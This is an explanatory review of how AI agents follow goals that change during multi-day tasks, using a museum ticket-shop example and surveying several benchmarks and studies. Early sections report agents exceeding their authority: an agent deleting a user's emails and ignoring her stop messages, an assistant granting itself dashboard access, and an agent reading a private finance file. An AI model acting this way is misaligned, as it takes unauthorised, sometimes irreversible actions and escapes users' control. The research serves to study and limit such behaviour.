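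Across 6,864 runs, covering four models in 24 combinations of model, settings and surrounding software, the agent did something it had no authority to do in 19.2% of runs (range 10.5% to 26.6%). More reasoning effort made no overall difference, and combinations that completed more tasks did not overstep less. On matched tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures and 17.6% of runs with hidden malicious instructions.

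Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask, and the tasks where they asked may have had clearer limits. The simulated user also refuses every proposal that goes too far, whereas a distracted person might approve one. All the tasks came from situations known to encourage overstepping, so the overall rate of 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. Each run was limited to five minutes, and Zhang and colleagues leave multi-day work to future research.

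An agent can also lose an instruction during a long run. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked her agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the instruction was apparently lost when the software condensed the text for the model, and the agent began deleting emails. It ignored her messages to stop, so she ran to her computer to halt it. If the only barrier before a destructive step is a sentence in the agent's context, that sentence may be lost during the long tasks where the user most needs it. A permission setting outside the model does not depend on that context.

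### Who may change the goal

A goal change is valid only if it comes from someone entitled to make it. Over three days, the agent reads emails from museum staff, comments in files and web pages, and any of these may contain a request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. A ranking like this helps against an instruction hidden in a web page, but it doesn't settle a disagreement between two people in the same organisation.

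Suppose the museum's marketing manager asks the agent to give members free entry, and the finance officer asks for a booking fee. The director can prevent most such conflicts by saying on the first morning who decides what. If finance sets prices and marketing sets the wording, the agent adds the fee, passes the request for free entry to the finance officer, and refers any decision that hasn't been assigned to the director. A newer message overrides an earlier one only if both senders have the same right to decide.

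People without that right can still supply facts. If the agent finds a memo in the files in which a lawyer concludes that the shop must not collect birth dates, the memo does not change the director's request, but the agent should show it to her before building the field.

The agent also does not gain authority when the person entitled to decide is away. In the incident that opens the Biometric Update article, a tester told a company assistant, whose job was to file access requests, that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. A director who will be away during the project should name a deputy, and the agent should postpone any decision that only she can make.

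There is little evidence on how well agents work out what to do when several people are each entitled to decide part of the goal. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, some of the pressures come as messages from other people, but each task has a single user with a fixed aim, so the study doesn't test this.

### When one task turns into another

An agent can also exceed its authority when the goal stays the same. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) describes agents that keep a legitimate goal but invent workarounds that go beyond what the user allowed for the original task. It proposes renewing authorisation whenever the task changes materially, with the system around the agent, not the agent, deciding whether it may take the new action.

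For example, when the museum's payment company shuts down the service the shop relies on, the director still wants card payments. To provide them, the agent would have to choose another company, open an account in the museum's name and accept the new company's fees. That means signing a contract, which the director never delegated when she asked the agent to build the shop.

An outside check makes sense because the agent is a poor judge of its own actions. If it judges each step by whether the step helps finish the job, it will usually approve a workaround. Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not change the rate of overstepping, which suggests that telling agents to think harder won't be enough.

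The difficulty with Soto's proposal is deciding what counts as a material change. Fixed rules, such as stopping before any payment, new account, message to outsiders or deletion outside the project's folder, are easy to enforce but cover only the cases that someone foresaw. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent that should have looked for a figure in its own workspace searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file, which none of those rules would have prevented. A second model could judge unforeseen cases but would also make errors.

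Hall's advice could help place some of these stops. He splits work at the points where a decision is needed, so an investigation ends in a brief, the brief leads to a design, and the design leads to one piece of the program. He also tells the agent in advance where to stop, for example before it changes the structure of the database. A user can set these stops on the first day, but needs a standing rule for changes that could come at any time, such as the payment company's closure.

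### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such errors, the assistant should work out which of its actions would be wrong if it had misjudged what the user wants, and check with the user where that seems necessary. When a request to an agent lacks detail, OpenAI expects the model to fill in the gaps itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This resembles the division between a greeting that the agent can write itself and a departure time that it should ask about, but OpenAI emphasizes effects outside the conversation.

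Anthropic's approach is more general. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts teaching a model to follow "clear rules and decision procedures" with cultivating good values and judgement, and Anthropic wants Claude to have the wisdom to act well in all circumstances. Anthropic calls the document "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

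Both texts leave much to the model's judgement, which varies. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user before finishing in 45.6% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 8.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs with one set of surrounding software and 18.9% with another. A user who needs to be asked about a particular step should therefore name it in advance and, where possible, block it in the software.

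### How people supervise long runs

The largest account of how users divide decisions with an agent is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code because it owns the product, but it acknowledges that this is only one product. At the 99.9th percentile, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not its only cause. These figures describe a tiny minority of sessions, which run much longer than ordinary ones.

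According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted somewhat more often. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, though people who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it before their 750th session. Among Anthropic staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

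On the most complex goals, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic JS. The 3% of turns in Baumann and colleagues' data is not directly comparable, because it covers all turns and comes from a different group of developers. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the reasons for the stops and interruptions. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify vague requests (13%). People interrupted mostly to supply missing technical context (32%) or because the agent seemed stuck or slow (17%). Users could have stated the missing context at the start, so at least some of these interruptions were late disclosure.

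Permission prompts get less attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this because, as the company acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes the same fatigue, in which all approvals feel alike. Anthropic responded by making auto mode, which skips permission prompts, the default on most of its paid plans. The company found auto mode at least as good as manual review on every measure it tested, but it was testing its own product. Teams that used auto mode also produced about 25% more code changes for review, though this may partly reflect which teams chose it.

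For longer-running goals, Osmani recommends a stopping condition that a machine can check, such as a page that loads in under a second, and advises against vague aims like a better user experience. In the museum's shop, a program can check that nobody sells the eleven o'clock slot twice, but only the director can decide whether she still wants a calendar view. Most of the measured supervision involves developers who work next to a running agent and can interrupt it at any moment. The director is busy running the museum, so she needs the planned reviews to catch the problems those developers would notice by watching.

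## How well agents follow a goal that changes mid-task

Once the museum director has sent corrections to the draft, the agent still has to carry them out. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of message an agent can receive mid-task. An *addition* supplies something the first request left out, such as the group bookings. A *revision* corrects a detail, for instance if the director had asked for one-hour time slots and now wants half-hour ones. A *retraction* removes a requirement, as she does with the calendar view and later with the birth-date field.

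Each kind of change requires different work from the agent. After an addition, it can often keep what it has and extend it, although adding group bookings means revisiting the decision that each order holds one ticket. After a revision, it has to find everything that depends on the old value, such as the number of visitors per slot and the wording of the confirmation email. After a retraction, it has less to build, but it has to remove the calendar view without breaking the booking form that shares its code, and it must not restore the view when it rereads the first request.

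### A message 60% of the way through

Zou and colleagues built the InterruptBench benchmark from 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-sharing site, a map, an online shop and a shop's management pages. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task three times, so that the first request lacked a detail, got one wrong or included an unnecessary condition. It also wrote a follow-up message correcting the problem. The request and message together always specify the original task, so the researchers could keep its answer key.

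To time the message, the researchers first let the agent work on the faulty request alone and count its actions. They then replay the run, insert the message after 60% of those actions and let the agent continue. The table shows the share of tasks solved, calculated from the researchers' counts, with the same model's share without the message in brackets.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
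|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

After an addition to the goal, Opus 4.5 had solved about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and about 55% within thirty. The other models also levelled off after about ten actions, so an agent that had not adapted by then rarely did so later.

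The retraction results look odd because Opus 4.5 solved 30% of the retraction tasks without receiving the message, although Zou and colleagues required every message to change the correct answer. Either the condition that the message would have retracted made no difference in those tasks, or the agent ignored it. Either way, success after a retraction is weaker evidence that the agent followed the message than success after a revision, where almost no agent succeeded without the message.

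In a harder version, the first request had three faults, and three messages corrected them one at a time. Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks after the third message, about ten percentage points lower than when a single message was enough. DeepSeek solved 35 tasks after the second message and 34 after the third. Zou and colleagues read this drop as a sign that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, but it is a difference of only one task.

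Zou and colleagues also moved the message to other points in the run. Opus 4.5 did worst when it came after 20% of the actions (47%) and best when it came after 80% (57%), whereas answers in Gulati and colleagues' experiments usually became less useful the later they came. An agent on a website can usually repeat a search or change a form easily, so a late message does less harm there. Zou and colleagues report that smaller models do worse when the message comes late. However, their figures for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on all five sites at three of the four positions, which is probably a copying error, so that finding needs to be checked.

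### Two runs from the same saved state

InterruptBench has no run in which the agent gets the complete, correct request at the start, so its results don't show how many of Opus 4.5's failures came from the interruption and how many from tasks it could not do anyway. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of failure.

A coding agent begins a software repair, and at a chosen point the researchers save its files, tools and history. They then restore this state twice. In the *clean* continuation the agent carries on undisturbed, and in the *shifted* one something relevant to the task changes. To test the director's agent this way, the researchers would save its state at noon on day two, let one copy continue undisturbed and tell the other that the director no longer wants the calendar view.

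The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten in each of 12 families. The change can come at any of nine moments in each scenario, which makes 1,080 pairs of continuations per system. Every change must make it possible for an agent that ignores it to fail, and must leave at least one way to finish. To succeed after a change, the agent must meet the current requirements and preserve all work that is still valid, including other people's. The run fails if any check fails.

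The researchers tested 17 systems, each a model plus the software that runs it, and all of them did worse after the goal changed. In the table, paired success is the share of pairs in which both continuations succeeded, plus the tasks the agent finished before the change could arrive. Retention is the share of clean successes that the agent repeated in the shifted run. For GPT-6 Astra, retention is 20.34 ÷ 67.35, or 30%.

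| System | Clean | Shifted | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% | 25.12% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |

Part of the drop comes from stricter marking. A shifted run must pass every kind of check that applies to an undisturbed run, plus others, such as whether the agent looked at the current state after the change and before its first edit. An agent that skips this step fails even if its program is correct. Chance also plays a part. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 24.79% of shifted runs, but in only 20.34% of pairs did both runs succeed. In the other 4.45%, the shifted run succeeded although the matching undisturbed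 run failed.

The strongest systems did worse when the goal changed late in the task. GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20 points lower when the change came at the three latest moments than at the three earliest, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 15 points lower. Some weaker systems did slightly better with late changes, but their success was low overall.

### The three families that concern goals

Only three of the twelve families in SWE-Shift change the agent's goal or what it knows about that goal. Seven change the code, the tools or the running programs, as when a colleague edits the file the agent is working on. The other two make the agent's evidence out of date or attach it to the wrong session. The fall from 67.35% to 24.79% is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra handles a user who changes her mind.

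In the disclosure family, the goal stays fixed but a hidden constraint becomes visible. This is like the director mentioning on day two that sales must flow into the accounting software. Paired success was zero for 13 of the 17 systems, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached 16.2% and GPT-6 Astra 14.9%. A zero can also mean that a system couldn't do the underlying repairs, because paired success requires the clean run to succeed too. The weakest systems succeeded on only about 11% of clean runs across the benchmark.

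In the corrective feedback family, the goal again stays the same, but new evidence shows that the agent believed or built something wrong. In one case, a reviewer of the data-analysis library scikit-learn wants one list entry to appear directly after another. GPT-5.6 Sol put it there and the program worked, but the run failed because the agent had also added a test, which many developers would have welcomed, to a file outside the permitted area.

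Only the goal revision family changes the goal itself, and therefore the test for success. In one case, the original request is for the code checker Pylint to skip its search for duplicate code when a setting is zero. The revised request adds that Pylint must not even read the files. GPT-5.6 Sol added an early exit where Pylint reads the files, but the check showed that Pylint still compared files.

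Huang and colleagues plot the rates for feedback and goal revision without discussing them, but they publish two full runs by GPT-5.6 Sol for each family. The model failed after the change in all six runs on disclosure, feedback and goal revision. It had also failed the clean run in both goal revision cases, so those two failures can't be attributed to the change.

### A developer who reveals requirements one at a time

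Each SWE-Shift scenario contains one change, whereas *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) simulates a developer who repeatedly returns with feedback. It uses 75 demanding programming tasks, 25 from each of three existing benchmarks. A language model plays the user and has the full instructions, but it opens with a vague request, comments on the agent's plan, inspects the agent's files, and then adds requirements and corrections, usually one at a time. This simulated user imitates the "expert nitpicker" that Baumann and colleagues found most often in real coding sessions.

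The researchers ran the original task's tests on the final program to check whether it was correct. They also ran each task the usual way, with all the requirements in the first message.

| Model | Everything at the start | Revealed by the simulated developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
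| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models succeeded about half as often as on the ordinary version and took more than three times as many steps. The cost per task for Opus 4.8 rose from $5.09 to $11.80. The test used only 75 tasks and two simulated users, so the 95% interval for Opus 4.8's success rate is wide, from 20.2% to 34.3%. The researchers ran the ordinary version only once.

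Revealing requirements gradually explains only part of the loss. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a cooperative user who explains the task when the agent asks. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of tasks with this user and 22.7% with the nitpicker played by the same model, so even with the cooperative user its score was about 21 points lower than with no simulated user. Part of that loss came from the simulated user, who sometimes never mentioned a requirement that the final tests check.

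The agents found out most of what the developer wanted. A language model compared each program with a list of the task's goals, and by the end GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed over 90% of them on average. Nearly all the programs that passed the tests scored above 90%, but so did many that failed, since the score measures whether the agent addressed each goal, not whether its code works.

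### Changes the user considers and rejects

People also suggest changes and then drop them. The director might ask whether the shop should take bank transfers instead of cards, then write that she would rather keep cards. The goal has not changed, so the agent should carry on as before.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow a changing goal, using Intent-Eval, a set of 414 short tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and calls to software tools. The tasks are conversations in which the model answers in text, so it has no partly finished work to repair. In the paper's example, a customer buys four bags for a total of $300 and then suggests two bags instead. The correct answer becomes $150 if she accepts her own suggestion and stays at $300 if she rejects it. The researchers score only the final reply.

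| What the user does | Average accuracy of eight models |
|---|---|
| States the whole task in one message | 91.7% |
| Spreads the same task over several messages | 55.4% |
| Also clarifies one detail twice, without changing it | 51.0% |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

Spreading the task over several messages lowers accuracy by 36 points, by far the largest loss. An accepted change lowers it by a few more points, but two harmless clarifications lower it almost as much. A rejected proposal lowers it somewhat more than either, although it leaves the task unchanged. Even when the user put the whole task, the proposal and the rejection into a single message, average accuracy was 84.2% instead of 91.7%.

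The losses grew as the user made more proposals. After four rejected proposals about the same detail, the average accuracy of four models was 20.8 points below its starting level, compared with 8.1 points below after four rounds of clarification. Four more rounds of clarification after a decision lowered accuracy by about another 3 points.

In the programming tasks, the user only renames the function that the program must contain, so these tasks give little evidence of how a model would handle a change that forces it to rebuild something.

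### Changes tied to a stage of the work

A message that arrives after 60% of the actions can reach two agents at quite different stages, because one may have compared six flights while the other is still filling in the dates. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties each message to a milestone that every successful run has to pass, such as seeing the first list of search results. On average, agents reached the first milestone 57% of the way through, but for the typical task the earliest and latest agents were 36 percentage points apart.

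The benchmark has 181 tasks that start with requests to find things on real websites. Some changes add a requirement, and others replace one, as when a traveller who asked for a daytime flight decides on an overnight one. The third kind applies only if a condition is met, which the agent must check. For example, overnight flights might become acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

| Model | Share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
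|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also helped build the tasks, detected when an agent had reached a milestone and graded the results, so its first place for complete tasks is somewhat suspect. The number of requirements affected scores more than the kind of change did. Every model scored lower on tasks with about ten requirements than on those with about five, while conditional changes were the hardest kind for only some models.

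On 30 of the tasks with additions, DynaRev compared giving requirements step by step with giving them all at the start. Step-by-step delivery improved results in 32% of model-task pairs, worsened them in 28% and made no difference in 40%, whereas results halved in SWE-INTERACT. The difference may be partly due to how requirements arrive. DynaRev's messages give each new requirement precisely and at a sensible moment, while the simulated developer in SWE-INTERACT paraphrases, skips things and comes back to complain. A late requirement may also be easier to handle when gathering information on the web than when writing a program with thousands of dependent lines.

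AgentChangeBench (Rana et al., 2025) measures how agents recover when the goal shifts during a tool-using conversation. Web tasks add a difficulty, because the forms filled in and filters set for the old goal stay on the screen.

### Four ways to fail

An agent that *ignores the update* acts on only part of it or none of it. In one InterruptBench task, a user wants to compare walking and driving times to a university, then adds that the journey starts at Randyland, a spot in Pittsburgh. The failing agent may acknowledge the message but leaves the old starting point in the map's form and reports times for the wrong journey. In DynaRev, one agent checked a condition correctly and saw that a cheaper option was now allowed, but still chose the more expensive one.

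*Obeying a withdrawn requirement* is harder to spot, because the agent may have followed the withdrawal at first. For example, it might delete the calendar view on day two and add it again on day three while working through the director's original list. Chen and colleagues looked at the Intent-Eval tasks that models solved without a change and failed with one. After an accepted change, 31% of the wrong answers contained the old requirement, and after a rejected one, 60% contained the rejected proposal. They call this "mentioned-as-in-effect confusion". The overlap fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, and most wrong answers after an accepted change did not contain the old requirement.

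Agents also *break finished work*. In a SWE-Shift case on corrective feedback, the task was to stop the log-collecting program Fluentd from crashing when a connection closes during shutdown, and a second review then asked for quieter log messages. GPT-5.6 Sol made the messages quieter, but its edit also stopped the program from treating a missing confirmation as a failed delivery, which the reviewer had said to keep. Tests written for the original task often miss such damage. In another case, an agent working on the web framework Django deleted a function that a colleague had just added, and all 39 original tests passed.

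The last type is *forgetting earlier requirements as feedback accumulates*. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 287 failed runs from SWE-INTERACT. About a third of the labels were for requirements from an earlier message that the agent never implemented, and another third were for programming errors. Misunderstandings made up 14%, and requirements that the simulated user never mentioned made up 12%. The remaining labels, less than a tenth, were for cases where the agent broke something already correct while responding to new feedback. The tests may not have covered everything an agent could break, however.

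A single wrong result can fit several of these types. If the finished shop has no group bookings, the agent may have ignored the message, or it may have built them and then removed them while fixing the wheelchair slots. Telling these apart requires reading the trajectory, and each needs a different fix. Zhang and colleagues tried to catch ignored messages early by having a language model judge whether an agent's next few actions fitted each new message. The actions fitted in 67% to 69% of cases for each of the five models. But Gemini 3.8 Flash eventually met 72% of the requirements it had responded to at once and 70% of those it had not, so a prompt response barely predicted success.

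### What stronger models have fixed

Stronger models are much less likely to mistake something the user mentioned for something she wants. In Intent-Eval, a rejected proposal lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, from 34% to 24%. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell only from 62% to 59%, and an accepted change didn't lower it. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at or above 85% on programming tasks whatever the user did. But Sonnet 5 still fell from 95% to 62% when the user spread a task over several messages, so newer models haven't solved that larger problem.

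Stronger models also respond better to new messages and are more persistent. In InterruptBench, Opus 4.5 solved more than twice as many tasks as Mistral Large 3 when the user added a requirement mid-task, though it may be better at using websites in general. In SWE-INTERACT, Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the developer's first correction, before hearing the remaining requirements, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 continued until the developer had nothing left to add.

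Agents have improved less at preserving what already worked. In SWE-Shift, the best systems succeed more often in absolute terms, but they don't keep a larger share of their successes when something changes. GPT-6 Astra retained 30% and the much weaker Kimi-K2.6 retained 35%, though the comparison is not quite fair to Astra because its successes on unchanged tasks include harder ones. Giving five systems up to 16 times the usual text allowance raised paired success by only a few points before it levelled off at between 7% and 12%.

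Even the strongest models that Raghavendra and colleagues tested still forget requirements. They add that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still make technical mistakes and do more than the developer asked. Their runs averaged about seven user messages when Opus 4.7 played the developer. When GPT-5.5 played the developer, runs with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the agents averaged twelve or thirteen. The museum director would probably send more than that over three days, with daily reviews and questions in between, and each message adds a requirement the agent could forget unless something outside the conversation keeps track of them.

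## Recording the current goal and deciding which work to keep

A requirement record is an up-to-date list of the requirements in force. In a short task, the conversation can serve as the record, but over several days, compaction replaces earlier steps with a summary, so the agent no longer sees the whole conversation.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had a language model list 269 instructions that users gave before a compaction in 44 of the real coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. The next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% by a second model's count. It omitted only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from its own files, but nothing in the ticket shop's files would show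 that the director had told the agent not to email past visitors.

The losses also accumulate, because each summary draws on the previous one and a lost rule doesn't come back. In another test, agents rebuilt a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The software asked the model to keep the user's constraints, but the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. Task scores would not reveal this, since the scores of the models with the largest text limits barely changed however often the software summarized.

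Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-enacted the case of the Meta director whose agent deleted her emails. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, was told to suggest deletions and wait for approval. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when the user only told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

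If the software keeps the whole conversation, the history contains both old and new instructions, and the models in Intent-Eval often acted on one that the user had dropped. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, a tutorial from Google, warn that a model resuming after three days with a long history often "remembers" approvals that nobody gave, but they offer no measurements. The director may also not remember exactly what she approved.

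### What the record should hold

The museum's record might look like this on the evening of day three. It also includes the agent's guess about slot size, because other work depends on that guess.

| Requirement | Set by | When | Status | Work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed tickets | Director | Day 1 | In force | Database, booking page, confirmation email |
| Card payment | Director | Day 1 | In force | Payment page |
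| Calendar view | Director | Day 1 | Withdrawn on day 2 | Calendar page, code shared with the booking form |
| Birth-date field | Director | Day 1 | Withdrawn on day 3 | Booking form, database |
| 50 visitors per slot | Agent | Day 1 | Proposed | Slot limits |
| Group bookings | Director | Day 2 | In force | Database, payment page, confirmation email |
| Wheelchair slots | Director | Day 2 | In force | Slot limits, booking page |

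The "set by" column separates the director's wishes from the agent's ideas and shows whether the person named there had the right to decide. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a record in which the assistant's proposals stay pending until the user accepts them. Before an action with side effects, the agent's model looks up the relevant entry and checks whether it covers the action. If the check malfunctions, the action goes ahead anyway, which is tolerable for a calendar event but dangerous for a payment.

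Withdrawn requirements stay in the record with their new status. If the agent deleted the calendar view's row and later reread the director's first message, it would find a request for a calendar and no record that it had been withdrawn. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) marks entries as active, closed or superseded, separates hard constraints from preferences, and notes which entries depend on each other.

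The last column shows the agent where to look when a requirement changes. *RepoTrace* (2026) similarly links earlier requirements to the code they concern, so that an agent adding a feature is reminded what it must preserve. These links don't show that the code works, so the agent should also record what it has tested. It should record its progress too. In a case from *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), an agent had finished an audit but not started the comparison that was to follow. Without a note of both facts, it might repeat the audit or assume that the comparison was done.

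Keeping such a record can take little computation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and list the constraints in them, and the software attached the list to each summary. The summaries alone kept 17% of the constraints on average, while the list kept over 90%. On two-choice questions where one answer respected the constraint, accuracy rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The researchers inserted most of these constraints into long conversations they had assembled themselves, so the gain in real projects may differ. The list also only grows, so a constraint stays on it even after the director withdraws it. A record for changing goals therefore needs the status column.

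### How GitHarness chooses where to resume

An agent with a record of the current goal still has to decide which of its existing work to keep. *GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) saves each state of the requirements together with the work that met it. The name refers to Git, a program developers use to save versions of their files and return to earlier ones, and to the harness, the software that runs the agent's model.

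Each time the agent finishes a round of work normally, the system saves a version containing the complete current requirements and a copy of the work, such as the code or a draft report. If a round fails, the system saves no new version, so the failure can't damage an earlier one.

When the user sends feedback, a model called the Git Agent works out what she now wants. It can read the requirements of earlier versions first. It always writes out the full current requirement, not just a change such as "drop the calendar and keep the rest", and names the earlier version that fits it best. It doesn't edit the work itself.

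Next, the system decides how much to redo. If a saved version already meets the full requirement, the system returns it unchanged. Otherwise, an agent either patches a copy of the chosen version or starts again in an empty workspace. The instructions favour a fresh start for short calculations and patching for reports or code that would take a lot of work to recreate. The result becomes a new version, on a separate branch if the starting point was not the latest version.

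In the museum's case, suppose the director sends her three changes as separate messages.

| Version | Message | Requirements saved | Starts from | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First request | Timed tickets, card payment, calendar view, birth-date field | Nothing | Builds the shop |
| 2 | Add group bookings and wheelchair slots | All four, plus the two new ones | Version 1 | Keeps the page design and payment connection, changes orders to hold several tickets |
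| 3 | Drop the calendar view | Version 2's list without the calendar | Version 2 | Removes the calendar, keeps the booking form |
| 4 | Drop the birth-date field | Timed tickets, card payment, group bookings, wheelchair slots | Version 3 | Removes the field from the form and the database |

When a user withdraws a request, the Git Agent looks for the version just before the unwanted item appeared. The director asked for the calendar in her first message, so no such version exists, and it makes sense to start from the latest one. If she had added the calendar on day two and dropped it an hour later, the agent could have gone back to the version without it, but it would have had to redo anything else it had built in that hour.

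The saved versions help most when a user returns to an earlier wish. If the lawyer calls back on day three to say that the birth-date field may stay, version 3 already has the right requirements, and the agent has nothing to do. If the director instead wants the calendar back but not the field, no version fits. The Git Agent must then choose between version 2, where the agent would have to remove the field again, and version 4, where the agent would have to rebuild the calendar.

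GitHarness creates the same new version whether the director had group bookings in mind all along or thought of them on seeing the draft. It doesn't record which files depend on which requirement, so in version 4, for example, the agent still has to discover that the birth date also appears in the confirmation email. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a suitable version doesn't guarantee that the agent preserves the unaffected work, and they name finer tracking of dependencies as a next step.

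### Results against continuing and restarting

To test the system, Yang and colleagues built MTAgentBench by turning tasks from five existing benchmarks into dialogues with seven user messages each. They compared GitHarness with *continuation*, in which the agent carries on with whatever its harness remembers, and with *restarting*, in which the agent receives one merged request and an empty workspace after each message. The table gives results for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a harness called TCRAG, with 100 tasks per row.

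| Task | Continuation | Restarting | GitHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74% | 88% | 93% |
| Database queries | 69% | 66% | 80% |
| Search | 34% | 41% | 56% |
| Software repair | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Research reports (quality score) | 42.5 | 43.5 | 46.7 |

GitHarness also beat continuation in all 30 combinations of two models, three harnesses and five kinds of task. Its lead over restarting varied widely. With one harness, it solved 15 more search tasks out of 100 than restarting did, but only one more software repair task, which could easily be chance. With the other two harnesses, it solved 6 and 7 more repair tasks.

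Reusing work saved the most tokens (words or parts of words) on long tasks. With a harness called StackPlanner, continuation used 4.9 million tokens per software task, restarting used 3.6 million, and GitHarness, which keeps versions of the work, used 1.3 million. On short mathematical problems, GitHarness used more tokens than restarting, 60,000 compared with 27,000.

The dialogues favour a method that stores old versions. The researchers built each dialogue backwards from a finished task, inventing earlier versions of the request, so the last message always leads to the original task and its answer key. A dialogue may introduce a change that a later message undoes. In the software tasks, GitHarness most often returned an old version unchanged, which is possible only if the user goes back to a request that the agent has already fulfilled. The museum director never goes back to an earlier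 request, and her final list is new, so the agent would have to patch the shop every time.

In another test, the researchers forced GitHarness to start from the latest version, and its success on software repair in StackPlanner fell from 74% to 44%. They attribute the drop to losing the option of choosing an earlier version. But simple continuation, which also lacks that option, achieved 67%. The restriction must therefore have harmed GitHarness in some other way too, which makes the result hard to interpret.

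Yang and colleagues also tried conversations of up to 30 messages that mix two to four tasks. At 30 messages, GitHarness solved 84% of the mathematical problems, continuation 62% and restarting 59%. Some of these messages only ask the agent to continue or report progress. Scores cover only final results, so an agent would lose no points for needlessly rewriting a correct part if the new version also worked.

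### Plainer ways to update the goal

A user can restate the instructions that still apply. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. This takes one sentence, but the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it had just been repeated. The user also has to know when a compaction has happened, which a museum director won't. Labelling an instruction as important helped a little, raising the share of constraints that survived from 18.5% to 24.1% with one summariser.

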